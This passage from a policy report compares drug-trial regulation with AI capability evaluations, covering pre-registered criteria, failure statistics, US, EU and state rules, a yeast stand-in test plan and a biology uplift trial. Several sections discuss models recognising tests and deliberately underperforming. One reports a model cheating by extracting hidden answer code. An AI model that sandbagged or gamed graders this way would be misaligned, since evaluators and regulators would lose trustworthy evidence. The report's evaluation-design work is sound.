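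Their argument allows an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers would, not find everything it could ever do. Developers can give evaluators an advantage by providing a version without refusal training or letting them train the model on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. A developer with good security might therefore be able to rule out amateurs getting dangerous help from the model, but it would have much weaker grounds for ruling out that a government's hackers could. A developer that cannot meet the burden of proof has to treat the capability as present, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability.

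### A product that changes after the test

A diabetes tablet contains the same molecule ten years after its trial. A manufacturer that reformulates the tablet can still rely on the original trials if the new version produces matching drug levels in the blood. AI developers have no comparable measure of whether two versions of a model are equivalent. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that anyone in the distribution chain can train a model further or connect it to new tools, which makes it hard to define when a model is new enough to need another review. These modifications also make evidence harder to combine. Reviewers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but incident reports from customers who have each modified a model may describe different products.

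Suppose a developer sets a rule-out line of 50% on a hacking test, and its model scores 20%. If better tools double the model's odds of success every six months, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2 and then to 1:1, and the same model reaches the line within a year. The developer's original verdict would then no longer hold, even though it was correct at the time.

A capability verdict therefore needs to specify the version, tools and computing budget that the developer tested, leave a margin for foreseeable improvements, and have an expiry date. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked, as an open question, which improvements should trigger a new evaluation. Until someone answers it, a verdict can use a fixed expiry date, which is cruder than a technical trigger but easier for outsiders to check.

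The first test also has to come earlier. As Carpenter and Ezell note, a drug that fails its trials can be stored with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. An unreleased model could do damage if someone copied it, or while the developer was using it internally, so drug-style review just before sale would come too late for these risks. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, so its verdict has to allow for anything people might later do with them. These differences rule out a single, permanent approval, but a developer can still pre-specify each round of tests.

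### Recognising the test

Blinding in a drug trial hides information from patients and investigators, but the trial doesn't need to be hidden from the drug. Over the past few years, developers and outside testers have repeatedly seen AI models state that they are probably being tested, and have found that some behave differently when they classify a situation as a test. This is a practical problem because Astra can underperform without being detected.

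Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in an evaluation, but recognises 30% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will score 42%, which is below a 50% threshold for ruling out the capability. In a drug trial, failed blinding tends to make the drug look better, and a sceptical regulator can allow for that. In this evaluation, the bias makes the model look less capable, which is the conclusion the developer was hoping for.

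Testers can make tasks resemble ordinary use, or compare scores on prompts that do and do not suggest a test. They can also train the model on the tasks to bring out an ability it is hiding. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this training may work for skills people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It fails for skills no human has, because nobody can supply examples to train on. Testers can also set traps in which a model seems able to misbehave unobserved, but a model that passes may have spotted the trap.

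If a model does not conceal its abilities, its recognition that it is being tested is one more source of error, much like a side effect that reveals who is taking the drug. If it can conceal them reliably, the comparison with drugs no longer holds for any verdict that the model lacks a capability. A larger sample or a stricter criterion would not help, because the same bias would affect every measurement. A successful demonstration would still be good evidence that the model has a capability, because a model can't easily fake breaking into a computer, for example.

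### Secret tests and hazardous results

Drug sponsors can register their endpoints publicly because doing so does not change how the drug works. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may train on them and score well from memory. This would mostly cause false alarms, but publication could also let a developer that wanted a low score train its model to fail those particular questions. Open Philanthropy asks how easily a developer could do this without anyone noticing.

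The developer can still publish the success criterion, the scoring rule and a description of the tasks, and leave the tasks themselves with an outside body. Open Philanthropy also wants test designers to keep a representative private set of tasks and compare scores on it with scores on the public set. If a model answers 85% of the public questions and 60% of equally hard private ones, the 60% is the better measure of its ability.

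Some results are also too dangerous to publish. A detailed record of how a model helped someone past an obstacle in making a pathogen could help the next person get past it too. The FDA has long reviewed company data that the public does not see, so drug regulation can still serve as a model when results are secret, but someone independent has to receive the full record. A developer can tell everyone else what its criterion was, whether the model met it, and why it has withheld the rest. Outsiders will be able to check less than the COMPare team could, and tighter security may make access difficult even for approved evaluators.

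### Review in weeks

AI developers release new models far faster than the FDA reviews drugs. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator that took six months to review Astra would still have been reviewing it when GPT-6.2 came out.

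Much of the work therefore has to happen earlier. A developer can agree on its criteria with outside reviewers while the model is still in training, and can run slow experiments such as uplift trials on the model's predecessor. If the predecessor already gives dangerous help, the new model very probably does too. If it does not, that is only weak evidence about the new model, and the developer needs faster tests of the new model itself.

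Reviewers also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that the pre-release check in one proposal would bind developers only as far as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could keep pace with every release. It suggested that, with about five frontier developers, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. The short timetable makes pre-specification more important, since a reviewer with 30 days has no time to argue about which results should count as dangerous.

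### Harms with no outcome data

The FDA can estimate how often a drug damages the liver because doctors have recorded many cases of liver damage. Nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused with AI, and nobody could run a trial with a pandemic as its endpoint. Even a million conversations without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three per million, which would still allow for up to about 3,000 catastrophes in a billion conversations.

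AI evaluations depend on surrogate endpoints that a drug regulator would consider poorly validated. The FDA wants three kinds of evidence for a surrogate, but a developer can offer only a plausible link between answering laboratory questions and making a weapon, because it cannot observe the final outcome. It can test part of that link, for example by checking whether models that score well on written questions also help novices do harmless laboratory work.

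AI models may also cause harms that nobody has thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI evaluations to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A drug could in theory go wrong in endless ways, but reviewers know where to look for most of them.

The most serious limit on borrowing the drug model's statistics is that they cover only narrow claims. A developer can control its error rate for the claim that a model raises novices' success at a particular task by less than a stated amount, but it cannot calculate an error rate for the claim that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Getting from the first claim to the second takes an argument about the world, and people will disagree about that argument.

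Drugs and AI models also put different people at risk. Patients who take a drug with uncertain effects hope to benefit from it, but many victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have used the model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should evaluate safety and efficacy together, whereas AI policy has mostly focused on risk. A capability verdict covers only the danger, so whoever decides on release still has to weigh the benefits and who receives them.

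### What the law requires

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but existing AI laws mostly require developers to write down their own procedures, follow them and report the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes this approach as an emerging consensus.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a company defines its own measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, states which level of risk it will accept, and sends regulators a report on its evaluations before the model goes on the market. The European Commission does not approve models in advance, but it can demand information, fine companies, and order them to restrict or withdraw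 a model.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

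California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow the developer's own framework, but it cannot reject a framework for having thresholds that are too lenient or too vague. This gives developers a reason to be imprecise. It is probably harder to show that a company broke a promise to make a "holistic assessment" than a promise to treat any score above 50% as dangerous. A drug sponsor gains little from a vague endpoint, because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug.

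US federal policy is harder to describe because part of it is secret. The June order set up a voluntary process and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could have access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. By contrast, a drug company that the FDA turns down receives reasons and can appeal under a published law.

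*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the requirements | Who tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Congress and the FDA | The sponsor, with FDA checks | Yes, every new drug needs approval |
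| EU AI Act and code | The developer sets risk tiers under the code | The developer, often with outside evaluators | No advance approval, but regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A new regulator, without binding safety standards | Independent organisations | Yes, for dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A new regulator | Independent organisations | Yes, advanced models need approval |
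| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A new regulator, with binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, for unacceptably dangerous models |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's power to refuse. The SAFE AI Act would go further than drug law in some respects, because the government would run tests itself and could do so before a company used a model internally. It is also the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI replaced its leading model in about two months.

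### Whether governments should approve models

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. A regulator with a veto can require companies to run their tests in a particular way, because it needs the results to make its decision. It usually demands more evidence than companies would ask of themselves, so they test more. A company that expects to submit many products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers release models often, so this incentive might be even stronger for them.

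The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looks to the FDA for ways to oversee foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Supporters like approval largely because the developer would have to prove its case before release. The Noema essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies have already broken voluntary commitments. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering approval, but lists several things governments should work on before they apply it to frontier models.

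Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval exist yet. A regulator might never learn that a laboratory had built a model, might see only some of its tests, or might examine the original model but not a modified one. It might see every test and still miss the danger. The large computing centres that training requires make secret development harder, but small modifications need far less computing power. Oversight on the scale of banking would be expensive, as US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk to be the biggest obstacles.

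In an early memo, the AI Now Institute (2024) suggests that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than foundation models, because nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. For foundation models, it suggests drawing on financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. Reviewing finished applications makes sense for a tool that reads medical scans, but someone planning an attack will not submit their tool for review, and the dangerous ability is in the underlying model. Regulators also do not need a complete list of harms to test for a few severe ones, though they would have to make clear that passing those tests does not show a model is safe in general.

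Critics object that approval systems cause delay. People can die waiting for a late drug, and a late model could hold up useful work while less careful competitors move ahead. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision, so faster tests could make for faster approval. AI Now argues that flexible endpoints would let regulators match the tests to how people will use a product. Neither argument addresses competitors abroad. Carpenter and Ezell accept that national rules would need international coordination, though they note that European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, moved towards its standards rather than the reverse.

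Concerns about industry influence are harder to answer. Large developers can afford to comply with complicated rules that smaller ones cannot, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best where there are only a few companies to watch. A regulator might therefore become comfortable with an industry of few companies, which its own rules help to maintain. Developers also try to shape the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (October 2026), Hashim criticised a leaked draft law that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

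A developer that judges its own model has more influence over the verdict than any lobbyist could have over an approval agency's. An agency can at least leave a record of disagreements, as the FDA did when officials overruled its reviewers on Elevidys. This argument for an agency holds only if the agency publishes its standards and reasons, and the White House has not published its framework.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments need not choose between approval and the lawsuits and self-regulation that some critics prefer, since these often exist together. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage done by a pandemic.

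Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them. US drug regulation began in 1906 with only the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Stronger rules followed over the next half-century, as trial methods improved and particular crises showed the need for them. Reporting laws like California's could provide similar lessons about AI. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms from AI might be hard to recover from, and a government that waited for one before acting could lose the chance to use what it had learned.

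## Writing the criteria for a capability evaluation in advance

A developer that presumes its model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise still has to decide what evidence would be enough. To decide this before it sees the scores, it has to settle questions that drug sponsors rarely face, such as how to score a model that cheats.

### The order of the work

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-phase protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system. Evaluators first decide what they want to learn and how precisely, then choose the methods and analysis, and then write a project plan. Before collecting any data, they deposit all of this in a time-stamped repository (step 3.2). In the remaining phases, they run the tests, analyse the results and draw conclusions. In the last step (6.4), they file a final report alongside the original plan and explain every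 departure from it.

The registration can be public or private, so a developer with hazardous test material could file its plan privately with a trusted outside body. Evaluators may change the plan later, for example if they find unclear instructions in a pilot run, provided they record and explain the change. Carro and colleagues also want outsiders to comment on the plan before testing starts. This makes it harder to run an evaluation first and "pre-register" it afterwards, because reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made once the evaluation is finished.

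One of the paper's six worked cases is an invented comparison of two face recognition systems. Police use system A to search recordings from airports and stations for suspects, and the authorities want to know whether system B is better. Three evaluators have 18 weeks and $100,000. They write the plan in the first week and spend the next two weeks collecting comments from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and others. They choose last year's recordings over public benchmarks because the systems' makers may have trained on the benchmarks. Both systems run on their default settings so that nobody can tune one to win. The evaluators test them on 1,000 hours of video at one snapshot a second, or 3.6 million snapshots (the paper prints 360,000), and 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of gender, age and race. They want to estimate every error rate to within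 1%, including in each of the 150 groups.

A statistician who read this plan in the second week could point out two problems while they were still easy to fix. Ten faces per group are too few, because thousands of snapshots of the same person are not independent. If a system recognises some people almost always and others almost never, a success rate estimated from ten people will typically be off by ten percentage points or more. The plan also compares the two systems on five measures in 150 groups without naming a primary measure. At the usual 5% level, about 37 of those 750 comparisons would be significant even if the systems were equally good.

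The evaluators in this example do not state which result would justify replacing system A, because someone else makes that decision. Carro and colleagues also exclude the use of results in release decisions from their protocol. But a capability verdict needs a decision rule. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting on AI evaluations, would have evaluators register their thresholds, decision rules and expected score before the run. The expected score is useful because a result far below it may mean that the software broke or the model deliberately underperformed.

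The protocol's designers consider it unsuitable for evaluations with very short timelines and less applicable to uplift trials, which can follow established methods from psychology. They have not yet worked out who should receive the registrations or how to handle hazardous information.

### Choosing the measure

The plan should begin with a specific threat and a specific decision. For example, a developer could ask whether a criminal without technical training could use version 4.1 to break into a small company's network, and use the answer to decide whether to release that version without stronger safeguards. "Is the model dangerous at hacking?" is too vague to test. The decision also affects how much safety margin the developer needs, and publishing the model's weights requires a larger one.

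The developer then names one primary measure, usually the success rate on a proxy task that stands in for the real attack. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind any conclusion that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities: the evaluators considered all the relevant threats, the proxy task is valid, and elicitation was adequate. They argue that developers should publish and justify each assumption, and that outside experts should review the justifications.

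A valid proxy, in their sense, is a task that a model must be able to do in order to do the dangerous one. Suppose the proxy for breaking into a company is writing code that exploits a software flaw. Failing it does not rule out a break-in, because the model might still persuade an employee to reveal a password. The developer would have to add a test of persuasion or limit its verdict to attacks on software.

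A proxy task for ruling out a danger has to meet a narrower requirement than a surrogate endpoint does. A blood marker is used to show that a drug helps patients, so improving the marker must improve their health. The proxy task only has to be a step that nobody can skip. The developer can check this with human participants. If some of them fail a written laboratory test but then complete the laboratory work, a model's failure on the written test is weak evidence that it cannot help in a laboratory.

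Success on such a proxy proves much less than failure does, because writing an exploit may be only one of ten things an attacker has to do. A rule-in criterion therefore needs either a much higher score or a task closer to the whole attack. The hypothetical laboratory test in the STREAM reporting standard has the same limitation.

As with elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart consider the other assumptions easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that requires none of the tested skills. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, such as that evaluators will have enough time to notice the first warning signs before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe that many of these assumptions cannot be justified at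 present, so the rule would stop a lot of development, and it would also tempt developers to overstate their case.

Declaring assumptions is useful even without that penalty, because it shows critics where the argument is weakest. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a version of this for GPT-5, in which OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for some of the facts.

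### How many failures rule out a capability

Suppose a developer measures how often its model breaks into a practice network, and decides that a success rate of 5% or more would be worrying. The model fails ten times in a row. This is weak evidence that its success rate is below 5%, because even a model that succeeded 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine.

After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

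(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, and after 30 it is about 9.5%. The developer needs 59 consecutive failures to exclude a 5% success rate and 299 to exclude a 1% rate.

A criterion that allows no successes will often fail models that are fairly harmless. A model that succeeds 1% of the time, well below the level of concern, has only a 55% chance of having no successes in 59 attempts. The developer can allow a few successes if it runs more attempts.

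| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to exclude a 5% rate | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

It has to choose a row of this table before the first attempt. Suppose it plans 59 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 93 attempts, where one success is acceptable. If the model's true success rate is 5%, allowing this extension raises the risk of wrongly clearing the model from about 5% to 7.5%.

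All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, so that one outcome does not change the odds of the next. Repeated attempts at a single task may come close to this, but they support a conclusion only about that task, because success rates can differ widely even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

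Suppose a model always succeeds at one in five of the tasks that matter and always fails at the rest. If the developer picks six tasks at random and makes ten attempts at each, it has a 26% chance (0.8^6) of seeing 60 failures in a row and wrongly concluding that the success rate is below 5%. If it picks 60 tasks at random and attempts each once, that chance is close to zero. A developer that wants to generalise should therefore add more tasks before adding more repeats.

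A rule-in criterion uses the lower end of the range instead. With 59 attempts, seven or more successes would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 5%. No successes would rule that rate out, and one to six would be inconclusive. The inconclusive zone is wide because 59 attempts are few, and the developer can narrow it only by running more.

The plan must also state what happens in that zone. In a 2024 protocol for testing models that act on their own, METR gave evaluators two options if the 95% interval included the threshold. They could rerun all the tasks, with a statistical correction for the extra chance, or treat the model as above the threshold. The second option follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer.

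Even a long run of failures rules out only success rates above some level, on the tasks tested and with the elicitation used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. An evaluation with an honest plan may therefore often be inconclusive, which makes it more important to decide in advance what must follow from an inconclusive result.

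### Several tests for one verdict

Extra tests can give a dangerous model more chances to be cleared, just as extra endpoints in a drug trial give a useless drug more chances to pass. Suppose a developer has eight independent tests of one capability, each of which wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time. If a good result on any one test is enough, a dangerous model has a 34% chance of being cleared (1 − 0.95^8). A developer that looks through mixed scores and emphasises the most reassuring is using this rule in practice, though few would adopt it openly. The rule would have cleared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored below the threshold on one of four biology tests even with refusals counted as successes.

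If the model has to pass all eight tests, the chance of false reassurance is at most 5%, even if the tests overlap, because it cannot be higher than the chance of passing any single test. However, if the tests are independent, a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each one will pass all eight only 43% of the time. To give it a 90% chance overall, the developer would have to raise its chance on each test to about 98.7%, which takes many more attempts.

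If the eight tests measure the same capability, the developer can avoid this problem by choosing the most valid one as the primary test and using the others to explain its result. If they measure different dangers, such as hacking and help with weapons, the developer needs to judge each result separately. A model that fails one test may then need safeguards only in that area.

### Fixing the effort, the grading and the human comparison

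A developer can meet almost any rule-out criterion by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, so it has to specify that effort in advance too. In its 2024 protocol, METR had evaluators improve the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. The computing budget for each task was at least twice what a person's labour would cost. If an expert earning $100 an hour needs eight hours, the model would get at least $1,600 worth of computing. Someone should also read the transcripts of failed runs to check that software faults didn't cause the failures. METR considered the effort adequate if another team could not quickly and predictably get a better score.

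The grading rules can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

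| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a developer had promised to treat a model as dangerous unless the whole interval lay below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed that criterion under METR's usual rule, where the interval reaches 40 hours. It would also have failed under the other two rules. A developer that compared only the central estimate with 24 hours could have reached either verdict by choosing how to count the cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark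 scores that OpenAI had shared.

A simple way to set the grading rules in advance is to count cheating and refusals in whichever way makes each criterion harder to meet, as successes when ruling a capability out and as failures when ruling it in. On a hacking test, evaluators may have to examine the cheating itself, since breaking into the grading software could be the skill they are testing for.

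The plan should include the analysis code too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Modelling choices have a larger effect now that the best models can do most of the tasks, because the estimates depend more on the few hard tasks that remain.

If an evaluation compares a model with humans, the plan should specify who the humans are, what help they get and how to count the ones who fail. The developer should collect their results before it sees the model's. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and averages the times of those who succeed. It warns that these people know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so their times are probably too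 long. If experienced staff needed only half as long, a model's two-hour time horizon would shrink to one hour without any change in the model.

### When the criteria go out of date

METR's 2024 protocol was an early attempt to write criteria that a developer could specify in advance and an outsider could check. METR designed it so that a small team could complete it in about a month. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a week of work. Evaluators averaged the model's success rate at each level and added the averages to get L. The model's "horizon" was then 4^L minutes. For example, a model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels and 0% on the other two has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

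METR proposed a single threshold, a horizon of one hour. Below it, METR considered it unlikely that using the model, or training a successor with up to four times the effective computing power, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR described this as very conservative and did not say at what score a model would become dangerous, so the protocol had a rule-out criterion but no rule-in criterion.

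METR's later time-horizon measure also uses human working time, but calculates it by fitting a curve to the results. By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Based on a six-month extrapolation, the model's written reasoning and assurances from OpenAI, METR still judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. This was consistent with the protocol, since crossing the one-hour line meant only that the most conservative argument no longer applied, but METR was now relying on a broader judgment instead of a fixed criterion.

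The tasks then became too easy. METR expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already called the larger collection nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours with an upper bound of 60, according to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR still publishes evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes other kinds of evidence, including incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's own AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research.

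This history supports the objection that fixed criteria become outdated, and is a good reason to give each plan an expiry date and to prepare harder tasks before the current ones become too easy. When tasks are too easy, models stop meeting the rule-out criterion and the developer has to apply safeguards, perhaps unnecessarily. It is more dangerous if attackers find a new route that the proxy does not cover, because the model may then keep meeting the criterion even though doing so no longer rules out the threat. The developer should therefore review the threat as well as the scores at each retest.

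Another objection is that developers will train their models for the test. METR considered secret tasks less important than one might expect, because a developer that wants a low score can put little effort into elicitation without knowing the tasks. Outside evaluators therefore need to do the elicitation themselves or check how the developer did it. The main exception METR allowed for was a capable model that its developer has trained to fail those particular tasks. Ordinary elicitation might not reveal this, so secret tasks are still worth having for important verdicts.

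Another objection is that developers will revise a criterion once a model crosses it. This is harder to answer, because revision is sometimes right. METR expected that a developer whose model crossed its early-warning line would often be right to pause and build a better test before paying for expensive safeguards. But it warned that developers would be under intense pressure to design the new test to give the result they wanted, and suggested that independent experts and, where possible, the public should scrutinise any replacement.

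A plan can also state that the old verdict stands until that scrutiny is complete, and that the developer will publish the results of both tests. A developer with a bad criterion would then have to keep unnecessary safeguards for some weeks, but it could not escape a verdict just by announcing that the test was flawed. Such a rule would have made Anthropic's repeated revisions of its research threshold easier to judge.

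### A plan for a harmless stand-in task

In this hypothetical plan, a developer wants to know whether its model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The test uses only baker's yeast. A laboratory prepares experiments that fail for a known reason, such as overheated water or a contaminated flask, and the model has to find the cause.

| Item | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Threat | A beginner uses the model to make a known pathogen; the main obstacle is working out why experiments fail |
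| Decision | Whether to release version 4.1 without stronger biology safeguards |
| Primary measure | Share of 100 different failed yeast experiments for which the model's one final answer gives the fault and a workable fix |
| Main assumption | A model that cannot diagnose yeast experiments cannot guide a beginner through harder ones; two outside microbiologists review this |
| Human comparison | 30 beginners with a search engine but no AI, and 15 working technicians, finish before the model starts; in a pilot, they solved 10% and 45% |
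| Rule-out criterion | 12 or fewer successes, counting refusals and cheating as successes |
| Rule-in criterion | 49 or more successes, counting refusals and cheating as failures |
| Inconclusive zone | Any other result; safeguards apply, and the developer may repeat the test once, on 100 new experiments |
| Elicitation | A version without refusal training; two staff spend two weeks on 40 practice experiments; computing budget of twice a technician's pay per experiment |
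| Grading | Two technicians who do not know whether a person or the model wrote each answer; a third settles disagreements |
| Other measures | Results by type of fault and by length of answer, for explanation only |
| Lodging | The plan is public and dated; an outside laboratory holds the experiments and answers |
| Deviations | A public log gives the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen the scores |
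| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |

The developer set the passing limit at 12 to rule out a true success rate of 20%, twice what beginners achieved with a search engine. A model with a true rate of 20% would score 12 or lower about 2.5% of the time, and allowing one repeat raises the risk of wrongly clearing it to about 5%. This assumes that the 100 experiments are a random sample of the kind of experiment the verdict covers. Within two tries, a model with a true rate of 10% would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% would pass about 43% of the time.

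A result of 49 gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is above 40%, which is close to the technicians' rate. With the repeat, the chance of wrongly ruling in a model whose true rate is exactly 40% rises to about 8%. The developer can accept this because an inconclusive result would require the same safeguards.

A leading model of late 2026 would probably score above the upper line on its first attempt, since Astra already beats OpenAI's expert-based threshold on virology troubleshooting. The plan would be more informative for a smaller model, or for one whose developer had removed biology from its training data.

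Suppose such a model finds 9 of the 100 faults and refuses to answer 5 questions. Without the plan, the developer could report a success rate of 9% and release the model without the safeguards. Under the plan, refusals count as successes, so the total is 14, the result is inconclusive and the safeguards apply. On the second set of experiments, the model finds 8 faults and refuses once. The developer then discovers that it had attached the wrong photographs to two experiments that the model failed. It records that it found the error after the scores were known, and counts both experiments as successes so that its mistake cannot help clear the model. The total is 11, which meets the rule-out criterion. The developer publishes both rounds and can release version 4.1 without the stronger safeguards until the verdict expires.

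## Weighing mixed results and choosing who weighs them

The yeast plan bases its verdict on a single score, but a developer usually has other evidence. This may include results from other tests, records of experts trying to get harmful help from the model, and perhaps an experiment with human participants. When the evidence conflicts, somebody has to judge it as a whole, and the verdict may depend on who does.

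### A trial of novices in a laboratory

A randomised uplift trial is the closest thing AI evaluation has to a pivotal drug trial. The research group Active Site and its collaborators ran the largest public one on laboratory biology in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but their only laboratory instruction was in safety.

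The researchers registered the trial before the participants began and filed the statistical plan later, but before unblinding. Participants knew whether they had a language model, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because couriers first mixed the samples from both groups. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the standard for passing a preliminary task because too few people were meeting it, and they reported the change in the paper. Two funders, the industry body Frontier Model Forum and the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

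To succeed on the primary endpoint, a participant had to complete all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the language model group did so. A drug with this result would have failed its trial. Most of the other results leaned in favor of the language model group.

| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 6.6% | 5.2% | p = 0.76 |
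| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | p = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, pooled estimate | Baseline | 1.4 times as likely | 86% probability of some uplift |
| Progress through the steps of a task | Baseline | Further on all four tasks analysed | 81 to 96% probability of some uplift |

These results are weaker than they look. With four secondary tasks, there would be up to a 22% chance of a p-value of 0.059 or lower on at least one of them even if the models gave no help. The researchers devised the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But someone who reaches the sixth step has usually completed the five before it, so a few people who start quickly can put their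 group ahead on every step. The probabilities in the last row come from an analysis of how far each person got, which allows for this.

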